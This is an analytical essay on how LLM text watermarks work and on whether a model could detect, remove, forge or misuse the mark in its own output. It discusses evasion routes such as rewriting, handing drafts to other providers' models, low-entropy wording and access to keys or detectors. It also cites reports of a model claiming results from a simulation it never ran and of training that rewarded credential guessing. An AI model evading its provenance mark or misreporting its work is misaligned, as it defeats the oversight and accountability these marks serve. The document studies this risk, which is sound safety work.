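# Whether an AI model could remove, forge or misuse the watermark in its own text

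## How text watermarks work and who applies them

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model writes. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test a passage for it and estimate how likely it is that the model helped write the passage. The watermark is meant to provide evidence of where content came from, known as provenance. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products since 2024. European law then spread the practice. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Anthropic announced its watermark that month, and OpenAI followed in October.

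Language models now also work as agents that send messages, write code and file reports with little supervision. A watermark in their text could help establish which system wrote what. A capable model may know that its text carries a watermark. How the watermark gets into the text and which component puts it there largely determine whether the model could remove it from its own output, add it to text it did not write, or hide messages in its word choices, which also carry the watermark.

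### From probabilities to a token

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list. The sampler, a piece of the provider's software separate from the model, then draws one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the step with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are likely continuations, "sugary" is not, and a random number ordinarily decides between the two likely words.

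A watermark changes where that random number comes from. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, write the step in two lines, which in simplified notation are:

ζ = A(preceding tokens, key)

next token = S(P, ζ)

P is the model's set of probabilities and S is the sampler. A is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input, though the output looks random. The key is a number known only to the provider. ζ therefore looks random to everyone else, but the provider can use the key to recompute it from the text.

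Marked text can be detected because its words are correlated with ζ. A person writes without knowing ζ, so the words of a human text are unrelated to it. The detector recomputes ζ at every position in the finished text and tests whether the words agree with it more often than they would by chance. It needs neither the prompt nor a copy of the model. Because ζ depends on the preceding tokens, the watermark does not favour the same word throughout the text. The key may make "overcast" more likely in one sentence and "grey" more likely in the next.

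The French company Mistral, which published its own watermark in December 2026, compares watermarking to coin tosses in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. A sequence of heads and tails generated from a secret seed looks perfectly fair, but anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the sequence and calculate how unlikely a match would be by chance. A real coin would match twelve given flips with probability 2⁻¹², or about one in 4,000.

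### The green list

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) sorts watermarks by what the key acts on. In some schemes, the key changes how likely each token is, and the model then samples as usual. The green list, the most widely studied scheme, works this way. In other schemes, the probabilities stay the same and the key determines which token is sampled.

Before choosing each token, the sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token, which makes green tokens somewhat more likely, and draws a token from the adjusted probabilities. The text still reads normally because the added amount is small and both lists nearly always contain a suitable word. The lists change with each token because the preceding tokens change.

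To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and counts how many tokens were green when they appeared. The test statistic is

z = (g - pT) / sqrt(Tp(1 - p))

where T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and p the share of green tokens that chance predicts. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a surplus or shortfall that arises by luck. Take 200 tokens and lists that each hold half the vocabulary. Chance predicts 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / sqrt(50), or about 4.2, a value that unmarked text would reach roughly once in 90,000 passages. (The calculation treats positions as independent, which repeated phrases violate, since the same words after the same context always get the same colour.)

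Detection is much less reliable on short passages. In a passage of only 20 tokens, the same 65% share of green tokens is 13, where chance predicts 10. The z-score falls to 1.3, which about one in eleven human-written passages would reach. If the green share stays the same, quadrupling the length doubles z. The provider sets the false alarm rate by choosing the z-score above which the detector reports a watermark. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms on human writing but causes the detector to miss more watermarked text.

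The scheme lowers text quality because it slightly alters the distribution the model's words come from. Nemecek and colleagues describe the loss as modest but measurable, usually as a rise in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. This loss is one reason to apply the key to the draw instead of the distribution.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The sampler draws several candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to score each candidate, and compares the candidates in pairs. The higher-scoring token in each pair advances to the next round.

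A single round with two words shows the effect. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half, scores can only be 0 or 1, and at this point in the text the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. The sampler draws two candidates, which may be the same word. "Grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which happens one quarter of the time. Otherwise "overcast" wins because it has the higher score, so its probability rises from one half to three quarters.

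Under a different key, or after different preceding words, the scores might be reversed, and "overcast" would win one time in four. If the two words have the same score, a coin flip decides. Two random scores agree half the time and otherwise favour each word equally often, so the chance that "overcast" wins, averaged over keys, is ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ + ½ × ½, or one half. He and colleagues call a scheme unbiased if, averaged over the random numbers, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it.

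The same arithmetic works for a word of any probability p. If it is the only word with the high score, it wins unless both candidates are other words, so its chance of winning is 2p - p². If it is the only word with the low score, it wins only when both candidates are that word, so its chance is p².

| Probability from the model | When the key favours the word | When the key favours its rival | Average of the two |
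|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 98.01% | 99% |

A word's probability rises only from 1% to about 2% even when the key gives it the higher score, and the probability of its 99% rival hardly changes. Entropy measures how open a choice is. An even choice between two words has an entropy of one bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits. In unmarked text, half of all tokens have a score of 1. One tournament round raises that share to 62.5% if every choice is an even one between two words, but only to 50.5% if every choice is 99 to 1. To reach the z of 4.2 from the green-list example, the detector would need about 290 tokens of text with even choices, or more than 180,000 tokens of text with 99-to-1 choices.

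Real text mixes open and closed choices, and deployed systems run more than one round. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the number of rounds sets how strongly the key influences the text. SynthID-Text can also run in a setting that strengthens the signal but is no longer unbiased, which makes it behave more like a green list. Google has released a version for developers that works as a logits processor, a step between computing the model's raw scores and drawing the next token.

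Experiments confirm that detection depends on entropy. He et al. generated text with three open models at different temperatures. A lower temperature concentrates sampling on the likeliest tokens. With Gumbel-max, another unbiased watermark, the best established detector missed 0.6% of 200-token passages at a temperature of 0.7 but 18.5% at 0.3. At the lower temperature, it still missed 15.1% of 400-token passages. Part of this problem lay in the detector rather than the watermark, since a chi-squared test missed only 2.9% of the longer passages. That test did better partly because low temperatures make a model repeat itself, and the repetition leaves its own pattern.

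### Repetition and OpenAI's textGrain

A watermark is called "unbiased" if it preserves the model's word probabilities on average over all possible keys, but a provider that uses one key does not get that average. Xiang Li, first author on the technical report about OpenAI's watermark, explained this in an interview with Fan for the newspaper *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). If half the possible keys raise a word's probability from 50% to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, the average stays at 50%, but every individual key changes the probability. In Gumbel-max, the key and the context fully determine the token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. This does not make any single answer worse, but a user who asks for five different slogans may get repeats.

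OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, limits how much the key can influence each token. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the construction. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block a set of pseudorandom scores. The sampler favours high-scoring blocks as strongly as it can without using more than a set fraction of the entropy available at that step, and ordinary private randomness supplies the rest. The key therefore has considerable influence when many next tokens are plausible and almost none when the next token is nearly certain. The scheme remains unbiased.

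Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also worked out how much detectability this construction loses. They asked how predictable an unedited text of n tokens can become, as n grows, before no test can find the mark. Let Δ be the probability that the next token is something other than the model's first choice. A Gumbel-max mark stays detectable as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For textGrain in its basic form, Δ must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, which is a much stricter requirement. They trace the loss to the small fixed number of columns, or sets of scores, in the construction, and adding columns can recover part of it. Limiting the key's influence does not by itself cause the loss, since they built a toy scheme that uses exactly as much entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

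These results are for very long texts and don't show how the schemes rank at the lengths people actually check. The companies' own tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI reported that its scheme, textGrain, matched or exceeded the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Mistral compared schemes on 256-token outputs, at an equal loss of diversity and with a target of one false alarm in a thousand. It reported that its own watermark caught 91 to 95% of marked responses and that SynthID-Text and textGrain both caught fewer.

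### Who marks text today

Google was the first to apply a text watermark. It built SynthID-Text into the Gemini app and website, The Decoder reported, and released the code in October 2024. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) covered both the release and Google's test on live traffic. In that test, Google served watermarked text to a portion of Gemini users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference in the ratings. In a separate controlled study, human raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side found no difference in quality. Google ran the live test itself and reported only aggregate results, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source code on two open models. On prose, they found that the watermark had no more effect than changing the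 sampler's random seed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its watermark on 14 August 2026. The company uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. Users cannot switch it off. Models launched since 2 August have carried the mark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists nineteen marked models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark is applied in Anthropic's apps, coding tool and API, and, for nearly all the listed models, in the versions offered through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the default sampling settings.

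Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview. It is open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, along with selected businesses that must check their own output. In late November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test a text for the mark.

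OpenAI built a text watermark before 2024 but decided against releasing it. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which OpenAI published on 5 October 2026, sets out its new position and calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI's rollout is narrower than Anthropic's. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for users in the EU over the following weeks. For API customers anywhere in the world, the mark is off by default, but they can turn it on for select models. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. It shows whether it finds an OpenAI mark but gives no information about the user or the conversation.

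Under these arrangements, outsiders have good evidence about the methods but little about how providers deploy them. Anyone can run SynthID-Text on an open model and measure what it does. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how strongly the company applies it, the entropy below which it switches off, or how the company manages its keys. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this gap has harmed public debate more than watermarking itself has. Anthropic states that its mark carries no identifying information, unlike a multi-bit watermark, which encodes a message such as an account number. The published method is consistent with that statement, but a provider that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by trying the keys in turn, and no external test would reveal it.

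### Limits that the providers state

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the watermark as a signal with known gaps, most of which arise because short or predictable text gives a detector less evidence.

Short passages contain too few word choices for a detector to find the mark reliably. With a target of one false alarm in a hundred, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). An email of two or three sentences is much shorter than either. OpenAI reported substantially lower detection rates for mathematics, where wording is less flexible.

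Factual text has the same weakness in milder form. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. Proofread text can be long and still carry almost no mark. If a person asks Claude only to correct the grammar and punctuation in an essay, nearly every word returned is the person's own, and only the few corrections can carry the mark. A translation by Claude, in contrast, carries the mark throughout because Claude's sampler picked every word.

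Anthropic says that its watermark does not apply to code where an exact output is required, and that it survives mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models and also found a weak signal in code, with detection close to chance on both. Their results give slightly less support to the company's view that the watermark is harmless, since it lowered the share of correct programs by three points on one model, though the effect on the other was too small to measure. The weak signal is a serious gap for tracing the work of coding agents, because much of their output is code.

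Editing weakens the mark because each changed word removes evidence at its own position and alters the context the detector uses to recompute the next few random numbers. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. OpenAI's tests suggest that, at least for textGrain, editing must be very light for the mark to stay reliably detectable. Fan reports that detection in 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) also reports that editing can weaken the signal. Anthropic has published no comparable figures for Claude.

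The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence about who wrote a text. Its presence is stronger evidence, though weaker than readers may assume. Anthropic's test can show that Claude probably had some part in a passage, but it cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. It also cannot detect text from other companies' models, which use other keys and often other schemes. Detectors can also flag unmarked text by mistake. At OpenAI's target of one false positive in 100, a school that ran 10,000 unmarked essays through the detector would expect about 100 wrong accusations. OpenAI cites the risk of errors in both directions as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web.

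### Content Credentials

Anthropic and OpenAI also attach Content Credentials to certain files. These are signed notes in a file's metadata that record which tool made or processed the file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. For example, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential to PNG and JPEG images that Claude produces, without changing the picture itself.

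Any C2PA-aware tool can read a credential and verify its signature without a secret, so Anthropic offers a free public checker for files but limits access to its text watermark detector. The signature is either valid or invalid, while a watermark test gives only a probability. But a credential is stored beside the content and is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove it. OpenAI has therefore combined credentials with an invisible SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images since May 2026.

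Plain text carries no file metadata, so when someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email, the pattern in the words is the only mark that can go with it.

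## What a model can know about its own watermark

A model that tried to tamper with its watermark could use four pieces of information: that its text is marked, how the scheme works, what the key is, and whether a particular passage carries the mark. These come from different sources, and a model can have some without the others. Knowledge here means only information that can affect what the model writes.

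Public documents, such as Anthropic's announcement and the SynthID-Text paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), show that the text is marked and roughly how. A model trained on recent web pages may have learned both facts, but one trained before the announcement cannot have learned from its training that its text would be marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out in October 2025, ten months before the announcement, and its text now carries the mark. It could learn of the change only from something in its prompt, such as a search result or a user's document.

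A model that had all the public documents would still know only the outline of the scheme. Dathathri and colleagues computed each random number from the key and the four preceding tokens, and usually ran 30 tournament rounds. Anthropic has not said whether it does the same. Desyatirikov notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) that the company also does not explain how its sampler treats repeated phrases.

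In ordinary operation, the model never receives the watermark key, because the sampler holds the key and passes back only the token it chose. SynthID-Text doesn't change training, only how the sampler draws the next token. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the public version as a utility that works with any language model without modification. An agent working on its provider's serving code might come across the key, as it might a password, and ordinary access controls have to prevent that.

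A model can partly guess whether a passage carries the mark. If it has read its provider's announcement, it can assume that a long essay it has just written is marked and that a line of arithmetic is not. The guess is less reliable if someone has since edited the text. It is also less reliable for the six older Claude models whose mark may fail at unusual sampling settings, because those settings take effect in the sampler, after the model has computed its word probabilities. To check its guess, the model would need the key or the detector, or would have to notice the pattern in the words themselves. Anthropic still restricts its detector to approved organisations.

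### When no observer can notice the mark

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, worked out when noticing the pattern is impossible. Their definition takes the form of a game. An observer, which can be any efficient computer program, may question two systems. One is the unmarked model. The other is either the same unmarked model again or the watermarked version, and the observer has to work out which. It may send any prompts it likes and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. Only the key is secret. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

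| Pr(answers "marked" when the system is marked) - Pr(answers "marked" when it is not) | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. One example is 2^(−λ), which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for a 128-bit key. "Efficient" means the observer's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ.

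Christ and colleagues proved that every language model can have such a watermark if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

The construction almost never uses the same random number twice. The sampler writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness and tracks the entropy used. Once this reaches λ bits, the opening is almost certainly unique, and the sampler combines it with the key to generate the random numbers for the rest of the response. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible endpoint. For a text of length L, detection is therefore proven to work only if the entropy is on the order of λ√L or more. Responses with too little entropy stay unmarked, and Christ and colleagues show that this is true of any undetectable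 scheme.

Christ and colleagues had users in mind as observers, but their definition of undetectability covers any efficient program, including a language model. So if the watermark is undetectable, a model without the key cannot tell its marked text from unmarked text. The model does compute the probabilities behind its own words, which a user normally cannot see, but this gives it no advantage because the definition already allows the observer to query the unmarked model freely. Longer reasoning doesn't help either, since even a million tokens of reasoning is an efficient computation.

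The argument also assumes that the model has no information about the key. Under an undetectable scheme, training on marked text does not break this assumption, even though the key influenced that text. Collecting marked text and training on it is an efficient procedure, and undetectability means that no efficient procedure can tell marked text from unmarked text without the key. Access to the detector does break the assumption. Christ and colleagues point out that publishing the key ends undetectability because anyone can then run the detector, and a model that could submit passages to a detector would have the same advantage.

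The argument therefore holds for a model that has neither the key nor a detector, but only if the watermark is undetectable. SynthID-Text has a weaker guarantee.

### What SynthID-Text guarantees

Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several strengths of what they call non-distortion. The weakest is the property that He and colleagues call unbiased, which covers one token at a time. The version that Google put into Gemini meets a stronger condition, which covers one complete response:

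average over keys of P(response | prompt, key) = P(response | prompt) without a watermark

An observer who sees a single response, and has no other information about the key, therefore cannot tell whether it is marked.

The guarantee does not extend to a second response, because the key stays the same. When the same four tokens come up again in another response, every candidate word gets the same scores as before. In the earlier one-round example, the key raises the probability of "overcast" from 50% to 75%. One answer reveals nothing, but in a thousand separate answers that reach the same point by the same words, "overcast" would appear about 750 times instead of 500.

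Within a single response, the sampler avoids this problem by leaving the mark out when a context recurs. It could also store contexts from earlier responses, which would extend the guarantee to a longer series. Dathathri and colleagues mostly ran it without doing so, because stronger guarantees can make the mark harder to detect and require more computation. Christ and colleagues saw a similar limit in Scott Aaronson's scheme, an ancestor of SynthID-Text that he began developing in 2022. Text marked with Aaronson's scheme is indistinguishable from unmarked text only until two outputs share a long enough run of words.

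When a model writes one isolated reply, SynthID-Text gives much the same protection as an undetectable watermark. The guarantee does not cover an agent with a long record of its own replies, but such an agent may still be unable to find the pattern. Outsiders' attempts to find it give some idea of how hard that would be.

### The audit of Claude

In September 2026, Desyatirikov, a researcher at ITMO University in St. Petersburg, tested whether someone without the key could tell that Claude's text was watermarked. The test, which Gloaguen and colleagues had published in 2025, relies on repetition, which SynthID-Text's guarantee doesn't cover. The tester has the model make an arbitrary choice among four words many times, each time after text that combines one of ten beginnings with one of nine endings. A watermark computes its scores from the last few tokens, so each ending should shift the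 choice in the same direction whatever the beginning. Without a watermark, the endings should make no consistent difference.

The test statistic, S, rises towards 10 as more of the beginnings show the same shift. The tester then shuffles the results many times to see how often chance alone gives an S that high. S was 9 on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked with SynthID-Text, and 1 on the same model without the watermark.

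The test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked, in ten initial configurations. Desyatirikov varied the length and form of the context, the word list and the method of sending requests. In one configuration the model nearly always chose the same word, so that run could not have revealed a watermark. The other nine results are evidence only against watermarks that satisfy the test's assumptions.

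Desyatirikov identified one assumption that may not have held. The published test has the model copy the context from its prompt. If the sampler includes the prompt when it checks for repeated context, it treats the copy as a repeat and omits the watermark from the text the test measures. When the open model's sampler was changed to work this way, S fell from 9 to 1, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its sampler includes the prompt in this check.

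Two redesigned tests then gave false alarms. One gave a positive result on the unmarked open model because the wording of the request made some choices more likely. The other passed every check on the open model but gave a positive result on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet marked. In the final design, Claude assembled the context itself instead of copying it. Before collecting data, Desyatirikov decided that a detection would require a clear result on Fable, none on Haiku 4.5, and refusals that did not cluster on particular contexts. Claude Sonnet 5, also unmarked at the time, became a second control.

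The table shows the results of the final design, including a repeat in November. The p-value is an upper bound on how often shuffled data would give an S at least as high. The range is the gap between the contexts that most and least favoured the model's preferred word, so a range of 0.57 means 57 percentage points.

| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Listed as marked | S | p-value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
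| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 4 | 0.016 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

In September, the test gave a positive result on Fable and on neither control. But Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain contexts. Uneven refusals like these can create a pattern that looks like a watermark. The condition on refusals had failed, so the result was inconclusive under the planned decision rule. Using the noise estimate from Gloaguen and colleagues' paper also raised Fable's p-value to 0.055. An open model without a watermark showed a range of 0.59 under the same test, so the size of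 Fable's shift alone could not establish a watermark.

Anthropic's rollout then allowed a better comparison. By 8 November, the company listed both controls as marked, and Desyatirikov retested them with the same prompts. This time there were no refusals. Sonnet 5's range had risen from 0.12 to 0.47, and its pattern across contexts closely followed Fable's (correlation 0.86). Sonnet 5.5, which had carried the mark since launch, met the detection rule in full. Haiku 5.5 chose one word so often that S stayed at 0, but its pattern also matched.

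The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence in the audit. Neither a quirk of Fable nor refusals can explain why Sonnet 5 acquired the same pattern after Anthropic watermarked it. The match also suggests that the models share keys. But Sonnet 5's p-value of 0.016 fell between the planned thresholds, so that result was also formally inconclusive. Haiku 4.5 still showed no shift, and nobody has explained why. Unusual sampling settings cannot be the reason, because Desyatirikov used the defaults. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation of Fable's pattern, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm this.

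This evidence required thousands of controlled answers per model, and it concerns only whether a model is marked. The audit did not recover the key or show whether any particular answer carried the mark. A model writing an ordinary report has no comparable sample. An agent with programming tools and access to its own API could run a similar experiment, but it would face the same difficulties Desyatirikov did.

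### Traces of a mark in the weights

A model can also learn part of a watermark's pattern through training. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call watermarked text "radioactive" if training on it leaves a detectable trace in the model. They used a Llama 2 model with a green-list watermark to generate 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and then trained an older Llama model on different mixes of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

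The researchers looked for the trace by feeding marked text into the trained model and using the key to check whether the tokens it predicted were green more often than expected by chance. With 5% of the training text marked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵, even though the test passages were not used in training. When the tester could see only the model's answers, not its predictions, about 10% of the training text had to be marked to detect the trace. Further training on human-written text weakened the trace but did not erase it.

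The trace is weaker when the watermark uses more preceding tokens. A model can easily learn that one word tends to follow another, but any particular run of four tokens rarely recurs, so the model has less to learn from. Sander and colleagues tested this by training a model only on marked text and examining 30,000 tokens of its output. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the watermark used one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and only 0.04 with four.

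For SynthID-Text, the trace disappears with even fewer preceding tokens. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers and tested its output in batches of a million tokens. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, they detected the trace with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸⁷. They found no trace with two or three preceding tokens, and Dathathri and colleagues used four.

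A more sensitive test does find a trace at three tokens. In *TextSeal*, a paper on Meta's own watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,400 marked solutions to mathematics problems, then gave it the same solutions again and scored its prediction at each step. SynthID-Text's mark showed up clearly, as did two others. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues examined new text on other subjects, while this test reused the exact contexts from training.

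These traces don't amount to knowing the key. A trained model learns to prefer certain words after certain phrases, but Pan and colleagues found that this preference nearly disappears for phrases that were rare in the training text. The key determines the scores after every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible four-token contexts, and the hash function makes the scores for each one unrelated to the scores for any other. A model therefore can't work out the remaining scores from what it learns about common phrases. Deliberately training a model to imitate a mark can produce a stronger pattern, but it doesn't give the model the key either.

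In all three studies, researchers who held the key found the trace by scoring large numbers of tokens. They did not test whether the trained model could recognise or use the trace. If Claude models share keys, as the audit suggests, and newer models train on watermarked text from older ones, the newer models may be slightly more likely to write words that the current key favours. This tendency could exist without giving them a way to tell which of their words carry the mark.

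No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a language model detects the watermark in its own output. A fair test would have to mix marked and unmarked passages from the same model, because a model with access to its provider's announcement of the watermark could label all its own text as marked and usually be right. The test would also have to treat single replies separately from large collections, since SynthID-Text's guarantee covers only a single reply.

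## How far a model controls the choices that carry the mark

A model that knows about its watermark may still have no control over it. "Altering its own sampling" could mean that the model changes the probabilities it passes to the sampler, that someone rewrites the finished text, or that an agent changes the software or settings that apply the mark. In the earlier formula, next token = S(P, ζ), the probabilities are P, and the software consists of the sampler S, the hash function and the key. Rewriting changes only the finished text.

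### Probabilities, finished text and software

A model can change its probabilities without special access, because they are its output. Its training, the prompt and its own earlier words all affect the next token through P. But ζ depends on the key, so the model cannot predict which words the sampler will favour. It can reduce the key's influence on word choice by making its wording more predictable, or increase it by making its wording less predictable, but it cannot selectively choose or avoid the favoured words.

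Once the text has left the sampler, anyone who has it and some means of rewriting it can try to remove the mark. *VOW*, a watermarking scheme published in 2026, defines evasion as an adversary's attempt to remove the mark from content it already holds. If the marked model does the rewriting, the same sampler draws the new words and marks them too. Anthropic applies its watermark "at the model level", so switching to another Claude product makes no difference.

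The provider controls the marking software of a closed model. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that users of an open model have the weights and run the model themselves, so they can leave out any marking step that sits outside it. The owner of an open model therefore has to train the signal into the weights before release. In that design the mark is part of P, so the model and its watermark are no longer separate.

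An agent would need write access to the provider's serving system to change a closed model's marking software, and ordinary use does not give it that access. Customers control a few relevant settings, such as OpenAI's opt-in for API text and the sampling settings on older Claude models. An agent that builds and configures applications for a developer may have permission to change these settings, so its control over the mark depends partly on what the developer allows.

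### What counts as deliberate

A model deliberately alters its mark if it represents the mark, acts because of it, and would act differently if there were no mark. To represent the mark, the model must hold the information that its text is marked, and that information must be in a form that can affect its behaviour. The model need not mention the mark in its written reasoning, and the definition applies whether or not the model is conscious.

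Researchers can look for what a model represents but does not say, though only roughly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a tool that translates the model's internal activity at a given token into plain language. In one simulated conversation, the tool's descriptions suggested that an early snapshot of the model was treating emotional support as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In another, the model reported results from a simulation that, according to the descriptions, it had never run. None of the behaviours Anthropic lists from this analysis is a response to a watermark.

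The last condition, that the model would act otherwise without a mark, is harder to test than it looks. If a provider secretly switched off an undetectable watermark, the model would behave exactly as before, whatever its intentions. An experimenter therefore has to vary what the model believes and leave the mark itself alone:

D = Pr(acts | believes its text is marked) - Pr(acts | believes it is not)

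The model, task and instructions stay the same in both conditions. A positive D means the belief makes the act more likely. D can miss some deliberate acts. A model with a second sufficient reason, such as a request for shorter text, would act in either condition, so D would be zero even if the mark was also one of its reasons.

Suppose a user asks Claude to paraphrase an essay that Claude wrote. The paraphrase loses much of the original watermark and gains a new one. Claude would have complied whether or not it believed the essay was marked, so it did not alter the mark deliberately. If the user instead asks Claude to remove the watermark, the request can be carried out only if there is one. A model that complies then acts deliberately, although the purpose is the user's. Evidence that a model acted deliberately is therefore not evidence that it acted on its own initiative, nor is evidence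 of initiative evidence that it meant to alter the mark.

A short function carries almost no watermark, and the finished file can't show whether a coding agent kept it short because of the watermark. The agent did nothing deliberate if it would have written the same function while believing its output was unmarked. Only a comparison across many tasks, with D as the measure, could distinguish the two explanations.

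An agent may also pass its draft to another company's model for translation or polishing. The words that model chooses won't carry Anthropic's mark, though they may carry its own provider's. Some providers may not mark text at all. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was still working to extend its provenance measures to text. The handover is deliberate tampering only if the mark influenced the agent's decision, and not if the agent chose the other model only for its price or its skill in Portuguese. A log of the agent's actions would record the handover but not necessarily the reason for it.

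Training can give a model habits that weaken a watermark even if the model has no representation of it. *OpenStamp* (2026), which concerns marks built into open weights, describes how ordinary instruction tuning can leave such a mark strong in general text but weaker in answers to instructions, without anyone intending it. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and the guessing spread to other exercises. If training happened to reward wording that carries less of a watermark, a model could acquire that habit in the same way. The definition would exclude such a habit, but the detector would still lose just as much evidence.

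### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a model to tamper with its own mark has four premises:

1. Knowledge: the model knows, or has good reason to believe, that its text is marked.
2. Influence: it can change the text or the marking system enough to affect the detector's result.
3. Motive: it has a reason to do so that outweighs its reasons not to.
4. Success without notice: the detector's result changes as the model intended, and nobody notices the attempt.

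A model could tamper with its watermark if it knew enough about the mark, had enough influence over the choices that carry it, and could avoid being noticed. Whether it would do so depends on its motive as well. Evidence for one of these conditions does not make up for a gap in the evidence for another. The first three are linked, though, because a more capable model is likely to know more, control its wording better and be harder to catch, but greater capability does not by itself give it a motive.

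The direct evidence on what models know about the watermark concerns what they have had the chance to learn. Even Fable 5.1, which carried the mark from launch, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it would have to learn of the mark from its prompt or a web search. There is no direct evidence on whether any model then applies the information to its own writing.

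### Evidence on influence

Models can follow detailed instructions about their wording. In *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (2024), one model wrote instructions for leaving a pattern in text, another followed them, and a trained detector detected the pattern. This required no key and no change to the sampler. But the pattern came from the instructions, so the experiment does not show that a model can change a pattern it cannot detect.

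In a more recent test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to follow simple rules in its written reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword, while it answered difficult questions from three benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 did this more reliably than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model's reasoning may become harder to monitor. The result also shows that the model can control its wording while working on something else, which a model would have to do to affect its mark during an ordinary task.

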